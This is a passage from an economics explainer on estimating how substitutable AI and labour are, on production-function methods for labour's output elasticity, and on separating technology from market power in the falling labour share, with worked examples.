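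Part of the gap between 1.25 and 0.6 could be real, since a whole economy has more ways to adjust than a factory does. But when Oberfield and Raval allow the available technology to respond to wages, the elasticity for manufacturing rises only to between their baseline and one. The evidence therefore better supports a value below one for ordinary capital.

The value chosen for σ affects how much of the past fall in labour's share could be due to automation. Karabarbounis and Neiman report that the relative price of investment goods fell by 25 per cent worldwide after 1975, while the corporate labour share fell by 5 percentage points. With a labour share near 60 per cent, their equation implies that cheaper investment goods lowered the share by about 2.5 points if σ is 1.25. If σ is 0.6, cheaper investment goods raised the share by about 4 points, and automation, markups and other causes together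 must have lowered it by about 9 points.

### Estimates for AI

These figures describe machinery, buildings and older computers. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models AI in developing economies, notes that Oberfield and Raval's estimates are not specific to AI.

Bontadini and colleagues come closer by separating information and communications technology (ICT), which includes software, from other capital. Their data cover nine industries in twelve countries from 1998 to 2007 and from 2011 to 2019. Because they have several inputs, they use the *Morishima elasticity*, which measures how the ratio of two inputs responds when the price of one of them changes and the firm adjusts everything else. The elasticity between labour and ICT is 0.59 when the price of ICT changes. A one per cent fall in that price therefore raises labour's share of costs by about 0.4 per cent relative to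 ICT's share.

When Bontadini and colleagues simulate ICT prices falling by 10 per cent a year, labour's share rises and ICT's share reaches zero within 30 years. This extrapolates far beyond their recent data, in which ICT prices fell by only 0.6 per cent a year. They also warn that national accounts record much cloud computing as a purchased service instead of capital, which biases the estimated elasticities downwards. And software before 2020 could do far fewer of people's tasks than current AI can.

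The most direct evidence on AI comes from what firms pay for it. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Stevens's employer, Ramp, which processes other firms' card and invoice payments. The records show what each firm paid to online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and to the AI providers OpenAI and Anthropic from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. The analysis covers only firms that bought freelance work in both the first and second quarters of 2022.

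Stevens studies these firms before and after the release of ChatGPT. All of them could use it from the same day, which left no group without access, so Stevens compares firms that had spent a large part of their budget on freelancers, and therefore had more to gain from AI, with firms that had spent a small part. This design, known as *difference-in-differences*, removes lasting differences between firms and changes that affected all of them in the same quarter.

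By the third quarter of 2025, the share of spending that went to freelance marketplaces had fallen by 15 percentage points more among the most exposed firms than among the least exposed, and the share that went to AI providers had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens reports that the most exposed firms spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance spending. Dividing the second change by the first gives about 5 cents, which is closer to the 20- to 25-fold saving that Stevens also reports. For the next most exposed group, the reported figure is 30 cents, but it is statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens expects the true figure to lie between 3 and 30 cents.

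These figures roughly measure the cost of AI relative to people in tasks that firms have already handed over to AI, which is c_K/c_L in the task model. None of them is an elasticity of substitution, which would compare a change in quantities with a change in relative prices. A figure of 3 cents is compatible with a σ of either 0.5 or 2.

Even as a measure of relative cost, 3 cents is probably too low. It leaves out the time employees spend writing prompts and checking results, the cost of engineers and servers, and payments to other AI providers such as Google and Microsoft. The most exposed firms had also begun to cut freelance spending before ChatGPT came out. Some may have hired freelancers for a project that was ending anyway, in which case Stevens credits AI with savings it didn't cause.

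Freelance work is also easier to replace than most employment. Firms buy it one piece at a time, with a written brief, and can stop without dismissing anyone. It was also a small expense before AI spending grew. Freelance marketplaces' share of all spending in the Ramp data fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while AI providers' share rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. The rise is more than five times the fall, so most of the new AI spending cannot have come out of freelance budgets. The data do not show whether that spending replaced employees or other software, or paid for work that nobody did before.

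Estimates of the elasticity also depend on how the input is measured. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity between researchers at AI companies and the computing power they use for experiments. When the input is total computing power, the estimate is 2.58, which makes the two close substitutes. When the input is the number of experiments near the scale of the most advanced models, the estimate is −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that researchers and experiments are needed in nearly fixed proportions. Anyone who estimates σ for AI more widely must also choose whether to measure AI in dollars, computing power or completed tasks.

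### Values that models assume

With so little evidence, most models of AI assume a value. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, sets the elasticity between AI capital and labour at 2, and a model of automation and industry concentration by Firooz, Liu and Wang uses a calibrated 3.6. Yango's production function is

Y = K^α × [L^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is ordinary capital, a is AI capital and φ is the productivity of AI capital. AI and labour form a bundle, which the firm combines with ordinary capital in a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponent α on ordinary capital is 0.33, and AI makes up 20.6 per cent of the bundle's cost.

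In this model, more AI capital lowers labour's share whenever σ is above one, but it lowers wages only when σ is above 1/α, or about 3. Below that level, output grows by more than labour's share shrinks. The table shows the effect of 10 per cent more AI capital when ordinary capital and hours of work stay the same. The row for a σ of 2 is Yango's baseline, and the other rows apply the same formulas with AI's part of the bundle unchanged.

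| σ between AI and labour | Output | Labour's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +1.4% | +1.4% | +2.8% |
| 1 | +1.4% | 0 | +1.4% |
| 2 | +1.4% | −1.0% | +0.4% |
| 3.6 | +1.4% | −1.5% | −0.1% |

The changes in labour's share are percentages of the share itself, so a fall of 1.0 per cent takes it from 53 to about 52.5 per cent of output. Yango calls the baseline σ of 2 conservative because it is higher than most estimates for ordinary capital but still below the level at which wages fall. That is reasonable for wages, but the fall in labour's share follows directly from assuming a σ of 2. With a σ of 0.6, in the middle of Oberfield and Raval's range, AI raises labour's share in the same model.

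A σ of 2 between AI and labour can still be consistent with a σ of 0.5 between tasks, if cheaper AI leads firms to automate new tasks quickly enough. When machines do half the tasks, a 10 per cent fall in AI's price would have to lead firms to automate about four more tasks in every hundred to produce an overall elasticity of 2. Automating a little over one more in every hundred would be enough to raise the elasticity above one, and so make labour's share fall. Stevens's data show firms handing freelance tasks to AI, but not how many tasks move for a given fall in its price.

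### Which elasticity to use

| Question | Elasticity | Values to try |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to labour's share when AI gets cheaper at tasks it already does? | Between tasks | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| How does one firm change its mix of AI and labour, including new uses of AI? | Between AI and labour in the firm | 0.3 to 0.5 from ordinary capital, and values above one |
| What happens to an industry's or a country's labour share? | Whole industry or economy | 0.5 to 0.7 from ordinary capital, and values above one |
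| Do wages fall? | Whole economy, compared with 1/α | Values on both sides of 3 |

The range for the elasticity of substitution between tasks comes from indirect evidence. Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.3 to 0.5 from plant data. If firms automate more when wages rise, plant-level estimates exceed the elasticity between tasks, so theirs is more likely too high than too low. The upper end of the range, 0.8, is the value Acemoglu and Restrepo use.

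A common mistake is to count automation twice, by using an economy-wide elasticity that already includes newly automated tasks and then raising the fraction of tasks that machines do. A modeller can check for this by holding that fraction constant and halving the price of AI. If labour's share falls, tasks are substitutes for each other in the model, which needs separate evidence. If the share doesn't change, σ is one, and a lower AI price can change labour's share only by automating new tasks.

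A subtler error is to use a single firm's elasticity for a whole industry. The model then understates how far the industry moves from labour to AI when AI gets cheaper, because it leaves out the sales that firms using a lot of AI take from firms using little. A model has this error if its firms all keep their market shares however different their costs become.

Treating the elasticity as constant is also a simplification. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives an elasticity between AI and labour that depends on the scale of production, because training an AI model is a fixed cost. In some economic models, the elasticity falls as AI spreads. An estimate from today's adopters may therefore be inaccurate for smaller firms, or for the same firms ten years from now.

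## Estimating labour's output elasticity from firm data

The elasticity of substitution helps predict how labour's output elasticity will respond to cheaper AI, but it doesn't show how high the output elasticity is now or whether it has already fallen. To find that out, economists use records of many firms' sales, pay, purchases and capital over several years, usually from a manufacturing census or company accounts. The difficulty is separating what extra workers add to output from everything else that makes some firms produce more than others.

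### Choosing the output measure and the functional form

The researcher first chooses between a production function for gross output, which includes purchased materials and services as an input, and one for value added, which leaves them out. A researcher can justify leaving them out if firms need them in a fixed proportion to output, as a workshop needs a certain amount of wood per chair (Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer, 2015, *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators*). AI services don't fit this case, because a firm can buy them to replace workers without producing any more. Research on AI therefore needs a gross-output function, ideally with AI spending as a separate input.

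If labour's gross-output elasticity is 0.30 and that of purchased inputs is 0.60, labour's value-added elasticity under competition is 0.30 / (1 − 0.60), or 0.75.

Next comes the functional form, which determines how far labour's elasticity can vary.

| Form | What makes labour's elasticity differ between firms |
|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | Nothing, unless the researcher estimates separate exponents for different firms or periods |
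| Translog | The quantities of labour, capital and purchased inputs that each firm uses |
| CES (constant elasticity of substitution) | The same quantities, with one elasticity of substitution for every pair of inputs |
| CES with labour-augmenting productivity | The same quantities, and how productive each firm's workers are |

Even a Cobb-Douglas exponent can change over time if the researcher re-estimates it for each period. Demirer (2025), in *Production Function Estimation with Factor-Augmenting Technology*, uses overlapping windows of eight years for American companies and three years for plants in four other countries. *Constructive Identification of Heterogeneous Elasticities in the Cobb-Douglas Production Function* (2017) derives formulas for a separate set of exponents for each firm.

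The translog form adds squares and products of the inputs to the Cobb-Douglas form. Let l, k and m be the logarithms of a firm's labour, capital and purchased inputs, each relative to the average firm in the industry. Then

labour's elasticity = b_L + 2 × b_LL × l + b_LK × k + b_LM × m

Suppose the estimates are b_L = 0.30, b_LL = 0.02, b_LK = 0.02 and b_LM = −0.06. For the average firm, l, k and m are all zero and labour's elasticity is 0.30. A firm with the same workforce and capital but twice the purchased inputs has an m of 0.69, so its elasticity is 0.30 − 0.06 × 0.69, or 0.26. A firm with twice the capital but average labour and purchased inputs has an elasticity of 0.31.

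That last figure could be badly wrong for a firm that has automated. A researcher should expect a positive b_LK if capital and labour are complements, as most evidence on ordinary capital suggests. But if the firm doubled its capital because machines took over some of its workers' tasks, labour's elasticity has fallen, while the elasticity calculated from the formula rises. A translog function can track automation only if its coefficients change over time or if it includes a term for technology that the researcher can't observe.

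### Why ordinary regression fails

In logarithms, a Cobb-Douglas function for value added is

y = constant + b_K × k + b_L × l + ω + ε

Here ω (omega) is productivity that the manager knows about and the researcher doesn't, such as the quality of the firm's organisation. The last term, ε, covers measurement error and events that nobody foresaw. Firms hire more workers when they are more productive, so ω is correlated with the firm's inputs, and an ordinary regression of y on k and l gives biased estimates of the exponents.

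Suppose labour's true elasticity is 0.6 and capital is fixed. A firm that becomes 1 per cent more productive hires 2.5 per cent more labour, at which point the last worker again adds output worth just the wage. Its output rises by 1 per cent from the higher productivity and by 1.5 per cent (0.6 × 2.5) from the extra labour. Output and labour both rise by 2.5 per cent, so the regression gives an elasticity of 1 instead of 0.6.

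When a regression includes several inputs, it overestimates the elasticities of those that respond fastest to productivity. These are usually purchased inputs, in which case the regression underestimates labour's elasticity.

Comparing each firm with itself in other years removes only the productivity differences that stay constant over time. Ackerberg and colleagues note that this approach tends to give implausibly low elasticities for capital. Another approach uses differences in wages and other input prices to predict how much of each input firms buy. It works only if those differences are unrelated to input quality and firm productivity, and few datasets contain prices for every input.

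### Inferring productivity from what firms buy

In 1996 Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes proposed a way to recover a firm's productivity, ω, from its investment decisions. Their method assumes that, of two firms with the same capital, the more productive one always invests more. Productivity can then be inferred from capital and investment. In the first stage, the researcher regresses output on labour and on a flexible function of capital and investment. The function controls for productivity, so labour's coefficient should be its output elasticity.

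The second stage estimates capital's elasticity. Firms decided last year how much capital they would have this year, so this year's capital can't respond to unexpected changes in productivity. The researcher chooses the elasticity that leaves these unexpected changes uncorrelated with this year's capital.

Many plants report no investment in a given year, however, so economists can't use investment to infer which of those plants are more productive. In 2003, James Levinsohn and Amil Petrin used materials or electricity instead, since almost every plant buys some each year.

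Ackerberg and colleagues found a problem in the first stage of both methods. If the manager chooses labour and materials at the same time and with the same information, labour, like materials, depends only on capital and productivity. Once the regression controls for capital and materials, there is no variation left in labour to estimate its elasticity. The regression will still produce a number, because the flexible function is only an approximation, but that number generally isn't a valid estimate of the elasticity. The original methods work only in special cases, for example if workers call in sick at random after the firm has ordered its materials.

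Their own procedure postpones labour's elasticity to the second stage:

1. Regress output on a flexible function of capital, labour and materials, and keep the fitted values. These are output without the noise, ε.
2. Try a pair of values for b_K and b_L. Subtract the contributions of capital and labour from fitted output to get each firm's productivity.
3. Predict each firm's productivity from its own productivity a year earlier. The prediction error is the surprise.
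4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other values until the surprises are uncorrelated with this year's capital and last year's labour.

Last year's labour is useful because the firm chose it before the surprise, but it also predicts this year's labour. Some researchers get more precise estimates by assuming that firms also fix this year's labour in advance. *Is Productivity Advantage of Cities Really Down To Shift, Dilation, and Truncation?* (2026) makes this assumption because hiring and firing are slow and costly, and treats materials as fully flexible. The assumption about labour suits permanent staff better than freelancers, whom a firm can stop using at any time.

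All versions of the method also assume that, among firms with the same capital and labour, only productivity makes one buy more materials than another. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu (2023) point out that this assumption fails when firms have different markups. If two firms are equally productive, the one with more loyal customers may charge more, sell less and buy less material, and the researcher would mistake it for the less productive one. The researcher would need to know the markup to estimate the elasticity, but many studies estimate the elasticity in order to find the markup.

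### The problem with purchased inputs

Ackerberg and colleagues intend their procedure for value added and advise against using it for gross output unless firms need materials in a fixed proportion to output. Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers (2018), in *On the Identification of Gross Output Production Functions*, prove why it generally fails for gross output. A firm chooses its purchased inputs after it knows its capital, labour and productivity. If every firm faces the same prices, purchases vary only with those three, so the data can't separate their effects from the effect of purchased inputs.

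For example, suppose the true elasticities in a Cobb-Douglas function are 0.30 for labour, 0.10 for capital and 0.60 for purchased inputs. Elasticities of 0.225, 0.075 and 0.70 would fit the data equally well. In both cases, labour's elasticity divided by one minus the elasticity of purchased inputs is 0.75. The data determine this ratio, labour's value-added elasticity, but not labour's gross-output elasticity.

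Gandhi and colleagues solve the problem by also using information from the firm's budget. Under competition, labour's elasticity equals its share of revenue, and the same rule holds for any other input that a firm can adjust freely. If purchased inputs cost 60 per cent of revenue on average, their elasticity is 0.60, which rules out the second set of values. The researcher then subtracts the contribution of purchased inputs from output and estimates the elasticities of labour and capital from past decisions, as before.

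The full method doesn't require a Cobb-Douglas function. Gandhi and colleagues regress the revenue share of purchased inputs on all the firm's inputs, so every elasticity can vary by firm and year. They don't need to assume that the wage equals what the last worker brings in, which helps when employers may have power over wages. But their main version assumes that firms have no power over prices. If firms instead charge a markup of 1.2, purchased inputs with an elasticity of 0.60 cost only 50 per cent of revenue, and the method underestimates that elasticity.

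*A Generalized Control Function Approach to Production Function Estimation* (2025) presents a newer method that recovers the output elasticity of a freely adjustable input, and hence the markup, without estimating how productivity evolves. In the paper's simulations, this method has almost no bias, while the traditional approach has a large bias.

### Typical estimates

Gandhi and colleagues apply their method to manufacturing plants with more than ten employees in Colombia from 1981 to 1991 and in Chile from 1979 to 1996. The table compares their average gross-output elasticities with those from ordinary regression.

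| Plants | Labour, ordinary regression | Labour, corrected | Purchased inputs, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, all manufacturing | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Chile, all manufacturing | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Colombia, food products | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Chile, fabricated metals | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The two national figures for labour correspond to value-added elasticities of about 0.76 and 0.84. The first is close to the 0.75 that Cobb and Douglas estimated for the United States.

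*Labor Market Power and Technological Change in U.S. Manufacturing* (Traina, 2022) estimates translog production functions from census data on plants between 1972 and 2014. The output elasticity of production workers averages 0.18 times that of materials and energy, and this ratio hardly changes over the period. This is some evidence against a large fall in labour's elasticity, but it is weaker than it looks, because a translog function can miss automation that doesn't show up in a firm's input quantities.

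All these estimates are for manufacturing and predate generative AI. They are a poor guide to law firms, software companies or call centres, where AI can do more of the work and materials matter less.

### The cost-share method

The *cost-share method* needs no regression. A firm that minimises its costs gets the same extra output from the last dollar it spends on each input. Each input's elasticity is therefore proportional to what the firm spends on it:

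labour's output elasticity = returns to scale × pay / total cost

A firm with revenue of 100 might spend 30 on pay, 50 on purchased inputs and 10 on capital. With constant returns to scale, labour's output elasticity equals its share of costs, which is 30/90, or 0.33. Labour's share of revenue is lower, at 0.30, because the firm's markup is 100/90, or 1.11. A higher markup alone would change the revenue share but not the cost share.

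The method also assumes that the firm can adjust every input freely and has no power over the prices it pays. If this firm had a markdown of 1.25, so that an extra worker brought in 1.25 times the wage, labour's elasticity would be 0.38. The researcher must also know the returns to scale and the annual cost of capital, which accounts don't report. If capital really cost 20 a year, labour's elasticity would be 0.30.

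AI makes the assumption of free adjustment harder to defend. A firm may subscribe to an AI service months before it reorganises its work. In the meantime it pays for both the AI and the workers whose tasks the AI can do, so its cost shares don't reflect either its old technology or its new one. Averaging cost shares over several years reduces this error but makes a recent change harder to detect.

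### Revenue instead of physical output

Most datasets record a firm's sales in money, not the quantity it produced. Researchers usually divide sales by an industry price index, which removes industry-wide inflation but not price differences between firms.

Suppose the chair workshop has a labour elasticity of 0.6 and a markup of 1.2. One per cent more labour produces 0.6 per cent more chairs, but the workshop has to cut its price by 0.1 per cent to sell them, so revenue rises by only 0.5 per cent. If the markup later rises to 1.33, the same extra labour raises revenue by 0.45 per cent. A researcher who measures output by revenue would conclude that labour's elasticity had fallen by a tenth, although it is still 0.6.

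A regression on revenue can thus make market power look like automation. Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) also show, in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic*, that dividing an input's revenue elasticity, instead of its output elasticity, by its revenue share gives no information about the markup. For a freely adjustable input bought at a given price, the revenue elasticity always equals the revenue share, so the ratio is one whatever the markup. *On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions* (2022) shows more broadly that, under general conditions, revenue data don't determine the production function.

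The remedy is to collect data on physical quantities or firms' own prices, which is practical for cement or sugar but much harder for legal advice or software. AI may also change the quality of a service, in which case even a count of contracts or customer calls would mismeasure output.

### Technology that makes some firms' workers more productive

The methods described so far mostly assume that a more productive firm gets more from all its inputs in equal proportion. AI assistants may instead make workers more productive without making machines or materials more productive. In the task model, such augmentation changes labour's elasticity unless σ is one. If only some firms use these assistants, a single exponent for the whole industry is wrong for nearly all firms.

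Raval's *Testing the Production Approach to Markup Estimation* (2023) finds signs of this problem in manufacturing data from Chile, Colombia, India, Indonesia, the United States and southern Europe. Dividing an input's output elasticity by its share of revenue should give the same markup for any freely adjustable input. But in every dataset, markups calculated from labour are negatively correlated with those calculated from materials, and the two move in opposite directions over time. Differences in labour productivity between firms could produce this pattern, since a firm with more productive workers may spend less on labour and more on materials.

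Demirer allows for such differences by using the firm's choice between labour and materials. If a firm spends 30 on labour and 60 on materials and can adjust both freely, labour's elasticity must be half that of materials. Demirer then estimates the sum of the two from data on output. Compared with this method, a Cobb-Douglas function overstates labour's average elasticity by between 46 per cent in Chile and 113 per cent in Turkey. Part of the reason is that labour's elasticity is about twice as high in the smallest tenth of firms as in the largest tenth. A single exponent is therefore too high for large firms, and these averages give more weight to firms with higher sales.

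The size of the error is uncertain because Demirer estimates the Cobb-Douglas function with a different statistical method, which may account for some of the gap. Demirer's method also assumes that firms have no power over wages. If they do, spending on labour understates how much workers contribute, and the estimated elasticity is too low.

The choice of method can change the estimate of labour's elasticity by more than any plausible effect of AI so far. Demirer and Gandhi et al. both study Chilean plants from 1979 to 1996. Correcting for productivity nearly doubles labour's elasticity compared with ordinary regression, while allowing for differences in labour's productivity lowers a Cobb-Douglas estimate by about a third. Comparing one study's estimate from before AI with another study's estimate from after it would therefore reveal very little about AI's effect. The comparison has to use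 the same method, and preferably the same firms, in both periods.

### When AI is a purchased input

In *AI, productivity, and work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 senior finance executives at American firms. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65 per cent of AI spending at smaller firms and 54 per cent at firms with at least 500 employees. Firms often record this spending as running costs rather than investment. Capital per worker accounts for only about 15 per cent of the near-term productivity growth that the firms attribute to AI.

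Researchers who look for AI in the capital stock will therefore miss much of it. Where it appears instead depends on the dataset. Gandhi and colleagues count services among purchased inputs, so their measure would include AI subscriptions. Traina counts only materials and energy, so the inputs would exclude AI services, and the extra output from those services would look like higher productivity.

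AI spending can also bias methods that infer productivity from a firm's purchases. If one of two equally productive firms subscribes to an AI service, its purchased inputs rise and the method overestimates its productivity relative to the other firm's. Researchers would reduce this error by inferring productivity from electricity or physical materials and entering AI spending separately.

When a firm builds its own AI, its accounts may record the engineers' pay as an ordinary labour cost, which would make the firm's capital look too small. *Production Function Estimation and Capital Measurement Error* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2016) corrects for errors in the capital stock by using past investment to predict it. This correction can't help if the accounts recorded the investment as a labour cost.

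Economists have met a similar problem before, when firms began to buy in work such as cleaning, accounting and computer support. Giannoni and Mertens (2019), in *Outsourcing, Markups and the Labor Share*, model it with tasks. Let α be the combined elasticity of all the tasks that either employees or outside suppliers can do, and let θ be the fraction that the firm outsources. Then

labour's elasticity = α × (1 − θ)

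purchased inputs' elasticity = α × θ

Outsourcing lowers labour's output elasticity and raises that of purchased inputs by the same amount, leaving capital's elasticity, 1 − α, unchanged. Renting AI to do workers' tasks has the same effect.

Researchers who overlook this shift find false trends in markups. Giannoni and Mertens estimate the average American markup in several ways. When they hold labour's elasticity constant, the markup appears to rise from 1.36 in 1987 to 1.58 in 2016. When they instead hold the elasticity of purchased inputs constant, it appears to fall from 1.57 in 1987 to 1.41 in 2008. When they add the two inputs together, so that outsourcing cancels out, the markup is 1.45 in both 1987 and 2008 and rises only after that.

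The same thing can happen with AI. For example, a firm with revenue of 100 spends 60 on pay, 20 on purchased inputs and 20 on capital. It then replaces labour that costs 10 with AI that costs 7, and its output and price stay the same.

| | Before AI | AI rented as a service | AI owned as capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Purchased inputs | 20 | 27 | 20 |
| Value added | 80 | 73 | 80 |
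| Pay as a share of revenue | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Pay as a share of value added | 75% | 68% | 62.5% |

When the firm rents the AI, labour's share of revenue falls by ten points, but its share of value added falls by only about six and a half. If the firm has constant returns and no power over input prices, we can use its costs to calculate its markup and labour's output elasticity. Costs fall from 100 to 97, so the markup rises from 1 to 1.03 and labour's elasticity falls from 0.60 to 50/97, or 0.52.

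A researcher who assumes labour's elasticity is still 0.60 would calculate a markup of 0.60/0.50, or 1.20, and attribute almost the whole change to market power. One who assumes the elasticity of purchased inputs is still 0.20 would calculate a markup of 0.20/0.27, or 0.74, which would mean the firm sells below marginal cost. Combining labour and purchased inputs gives 0.80/0.77, or 1.04, which is close to the true markup.

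But the combined elasticity also hides automation, because it hardly changes when either AI or an outside agency replaces workers. The difference between the two cases appears only in the supplier's accounts. Giannoni and Mertens find that about 90 per cent of value added in professional and business services goes to labour, so outsourcing mostly moves pay from one industry to another. If the firm in the example had paid such an agency 7, labour's share of the two firms' combined value added would be 70 per cent. If an AI company had received the 7 and paid 2 of it to its own staff, the share would be 65 per cent.

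To check the effect of outsourcing, Traina uses household surveys to find workers in service jobs who say they work in manufacturing, and adds them back to the industry's labour costs. This changes the level of the estimates but not their trend. Researchers cannot do the same for AI, because an AI subscription has no such workers to add back. They need a separate record of what each firm spends on AI.

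### Checking an estimate

The simplest check is whether the estimates make economic sense. Labour's elasticity should be between zero and one for nearly every firm. In the estimates by Gandhi and colleagues, at most 2 per cent of plants in any industry are outside that range. The elasticities of all inputs should also sum to about one. A sum of 1.5 would mean that doubling every input nearly triples output, which is more likely to reflect an error than economies of scale that large.

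The computer's search for the best values can also settle on a false solution with extreme elasticities for capital and labour. Kim, Luo and Su (2019), in *A Robust Approach to Estimating Production Functions*, confirmed this by repeating the simulations of Ackerberg and colleagues. Researchers can guard against it by running the search from several starting values and rejecting any solution that depends on where the search started.

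Raval tests elasticity estimates by comparing the markups implied by labour and materials. If the two markups differ, at least one elasticity estimate is wrong, or the firm can't adjust one of the inputs freely, or it has power over the price of one of them. The test can't detect errors in Demirer's method, however, because that method sets the ratio of the two elasticities equal to the ratio of spending on the two inputs, so the markups always agree.

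An apparent effect of AI on labour's elasticity needs two further checks. The first is whether the other elasticities rise. With constant returns to scale, if labour's elasticity falls at firms that adopt AI, the combined elasticity of capital and purchased inputs must rise by the same amount. If all the elasticities fall together and output is measured by revenue, a higher markup is the likelier cause. The second check is to move AI spending from purchased inputs to capital and estimate the gross-output function again. Labour's elasticity should hardly change, since workers do the same tasks however AI spending is classified.

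## Separating technology from market power when labour's share falls

Labour's share of revenue can fall because labour's output elasticity falls or because the markup or markdown rises. A researcher who has estimated the elasticity for the same firms in two periods can work out how much each change contributed.

### The decomposition step by step

1. Estimate the output elasticities of labour and of an input that firms can adjust freely, usually materials, in both periods.
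2. Divide the materials elasticity by materials' share of revenue. The result is the markup, provided that firms have no power over the price of materials.
3. Divide labour's elasticity by labour's share of revenue, then divide the result by the markup. What remains is the markdown.
4. Compare the changes in the elasticity, the markup and the markdown with the change in labour's share.

Labour's share equals the elasticity divided by the other two terms, so step 4 uses logarithms, which turn the division into subtraction. Suppose labour's share of a firm's revenue falls from 20 to 16 per cent while materials stay at half of revenue:

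| | First period | Second period | Part of the fall in labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials elasticity | 0.60 | 0.63 | |
| Labour's elasticity | 0.30 | 0.27 | 47% |
| Markup | 1.20 | 1.26 | 22% |
| Markdown | 1.25 | 1.34 | 31% |

The division between technology and market power depends only on labour's elasticity. If the materials elasticity had really stayed at 0.60, the markup would still be 1.20 and the markdown would be 1.41, but technology would explain the same 47 per cent.

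If a researcher instead holds both elasticities constant, the markdown appears to rise to 1.56. If the researcher also assumes that firms have no power over wages, and calculates the markup from labour instead of materials, the markup appears to rise from 1.50 to 1.88. Both calculations attribute the whole fall in labour's share to market power because their assumptions rule out any other cause.

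### German manufacturers from 1995 to 2014

*Micro-mechanisms Behind Declining Labour Shares* (Mertens, 2019) applied this procedure to German manufacturers with more than 20 employees, using about 178,000 annual observations from official surveys. The surveys record the price and quantity of each product, so Mertens could adjust each firm's revenue for the prices it charged.

Mertens estimated a translog production function for each industry, assuming that firms can adjust materials and other purchased inputs freely but adjust labour slowly because German law makes dismissals difficult.

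Between 1995 and 2014, labour's share of revenue fell by 3.3 percentage points, from 0.268 to 0.235, and its share of value added fell from 0.759 to 0.688. Labour's output elasticity fell by 2.3 points, from 0.320 to 0.297, so Mertens attributed 70 per cent of the fall in the revenue share to technology. Mertens attributed the other 30 per cent, which is the widening gap between the elasticity and the revenue share, to market power.

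The published version of the study, *Micro-mechanisms behind Declining Labor Shares* (Mertens 2022), gives market power more weight, attributing half of the fall to it and half to technology. Much of the revision seems to come from a change of benchmark. The 2019 calculation assumes that a one-point fall in the elasticity lowers labour's share by one point, which is true only under perfect competition. In 1995 the elasticity was 1.19 times the share, so with market power unchanged, a fall of 2.3 points in the elasticity would lower the share by only 1.9 points, or 58 per cent of the total. *Fallende Lohnquoten* (Mertens 2022), a summary in German, reports that the newer calculation holds market power at its 1995 level, which is the better benchmark for explaining a change over time. The rest of the revision probably reflects new estimates of the elasticities and markups.

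The result is also sensitive to small errors. With the 2019 figures and the newer benchmark, technology would explain only a third of the fall if labour's elasticity in 2014 were 0.307 instead of 0.297, and five-sixths if it were 0.287. Estimates from different methods can easily differ by more than that.

Mertens tests the framework by showing that the elasticity, markup and markdown together account for 94 per cent of the variation in labour's share between firms. This is weaker support than it appears, because step 3 calculates the markdown from labour's share. Without the correction for measurement error, the three terms would account for all of the variation.

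The fall in labour's output elasticity happened almost entirely within firms, which suggests that its cause affected most of them. But the cause may not have been automation. As labour's elasticity fell, the elasticity of purchased inputs rose, while capital's was more stable. Mertens interprets this as a sign that firms were outsourcing work or moving it abroad. A decomposition that attributes a falling labour share to "technology" therefore doesn't show that machines took over the tasks.

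Some of what Mertens attributes to market power may instead be the effect of automation. The method keeps the translog coefficients the same for all 20 years, so it can miss automation and overestimate labour's elasticity in 2014. It would then overestimate the markdown too.

The markdown is large in any case. Mertens reports that by 2014 an extra worker brought in 42 per cent more than the wage, while markups were close to one. Firms with more than 250 full-time workers had an average markdown of 1.48, up from 1.37 in 1995. In firms with 50 or fewer it was 0.90, so they paid workers more than an extra worker brought in. In the 2019 estimates, the average markdown rose because large firms with high markdowns gained sales, while the markdown within the typical firm fell slightly.

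### Studies that give market power more weight

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, by Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020), contains the best-known estimates of rising markups. It finds that the average markup of listed American companies rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. If labour's output elasticity and the markdown stayed the same, that rise would cut labour's share by a quarter, for example from 64 to 48 per cent. Over roughly the same period, the US labour share fell less, from 64 to 58 per cent, by the measure that Traina cites.

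Their method calculates the markup from the cost of goods sold, which combines materials with production workers' pay. Mertens points out that if firms have power over wages, this markup includes part of the markdown. The cost of goods sold also leaves out much skilled labour, such as management and marketing. In a 2018 study, Traina added this labour and found that the average markup rose only from 1.1 to just under 1.2.

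Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, measures profits without estimating a production function. The difficulty is that companies own most of their capital, so their accounts don't show what it would cost to rent. Barkai estimates that cost for each type of capital used by American non-financial corporations:

annual cost = value of capital × (cost of finance − expected rise in the capital's price + depreciation)

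The full formula also adjusts for tax. In Barkai's example, laptops worth 70,000 dollars have a required annual return of 41 per cent, mostly because they lose value quickly, so they cost 28,700 dollars a year. *Pure profit* is the value added that remains after pay, capital costs and indirect taxes.

Between 1984 and 2014, labour's share of value added fell by 11 per cent and capital's share by 22 per cent, while the share of pure profit rose by 13.5 percentage points. Companies spent 49 cents on capital for every dollar of pay in 1984 and 42 cents in 2014. Labour's value-added elasticity, estimated from cost shares assuming constant returns to scale, therefore rose from 0.67 to 0.70, whereas automation should have lowered it. On these figures, higher profits account for more than the whole fall in labour's share.

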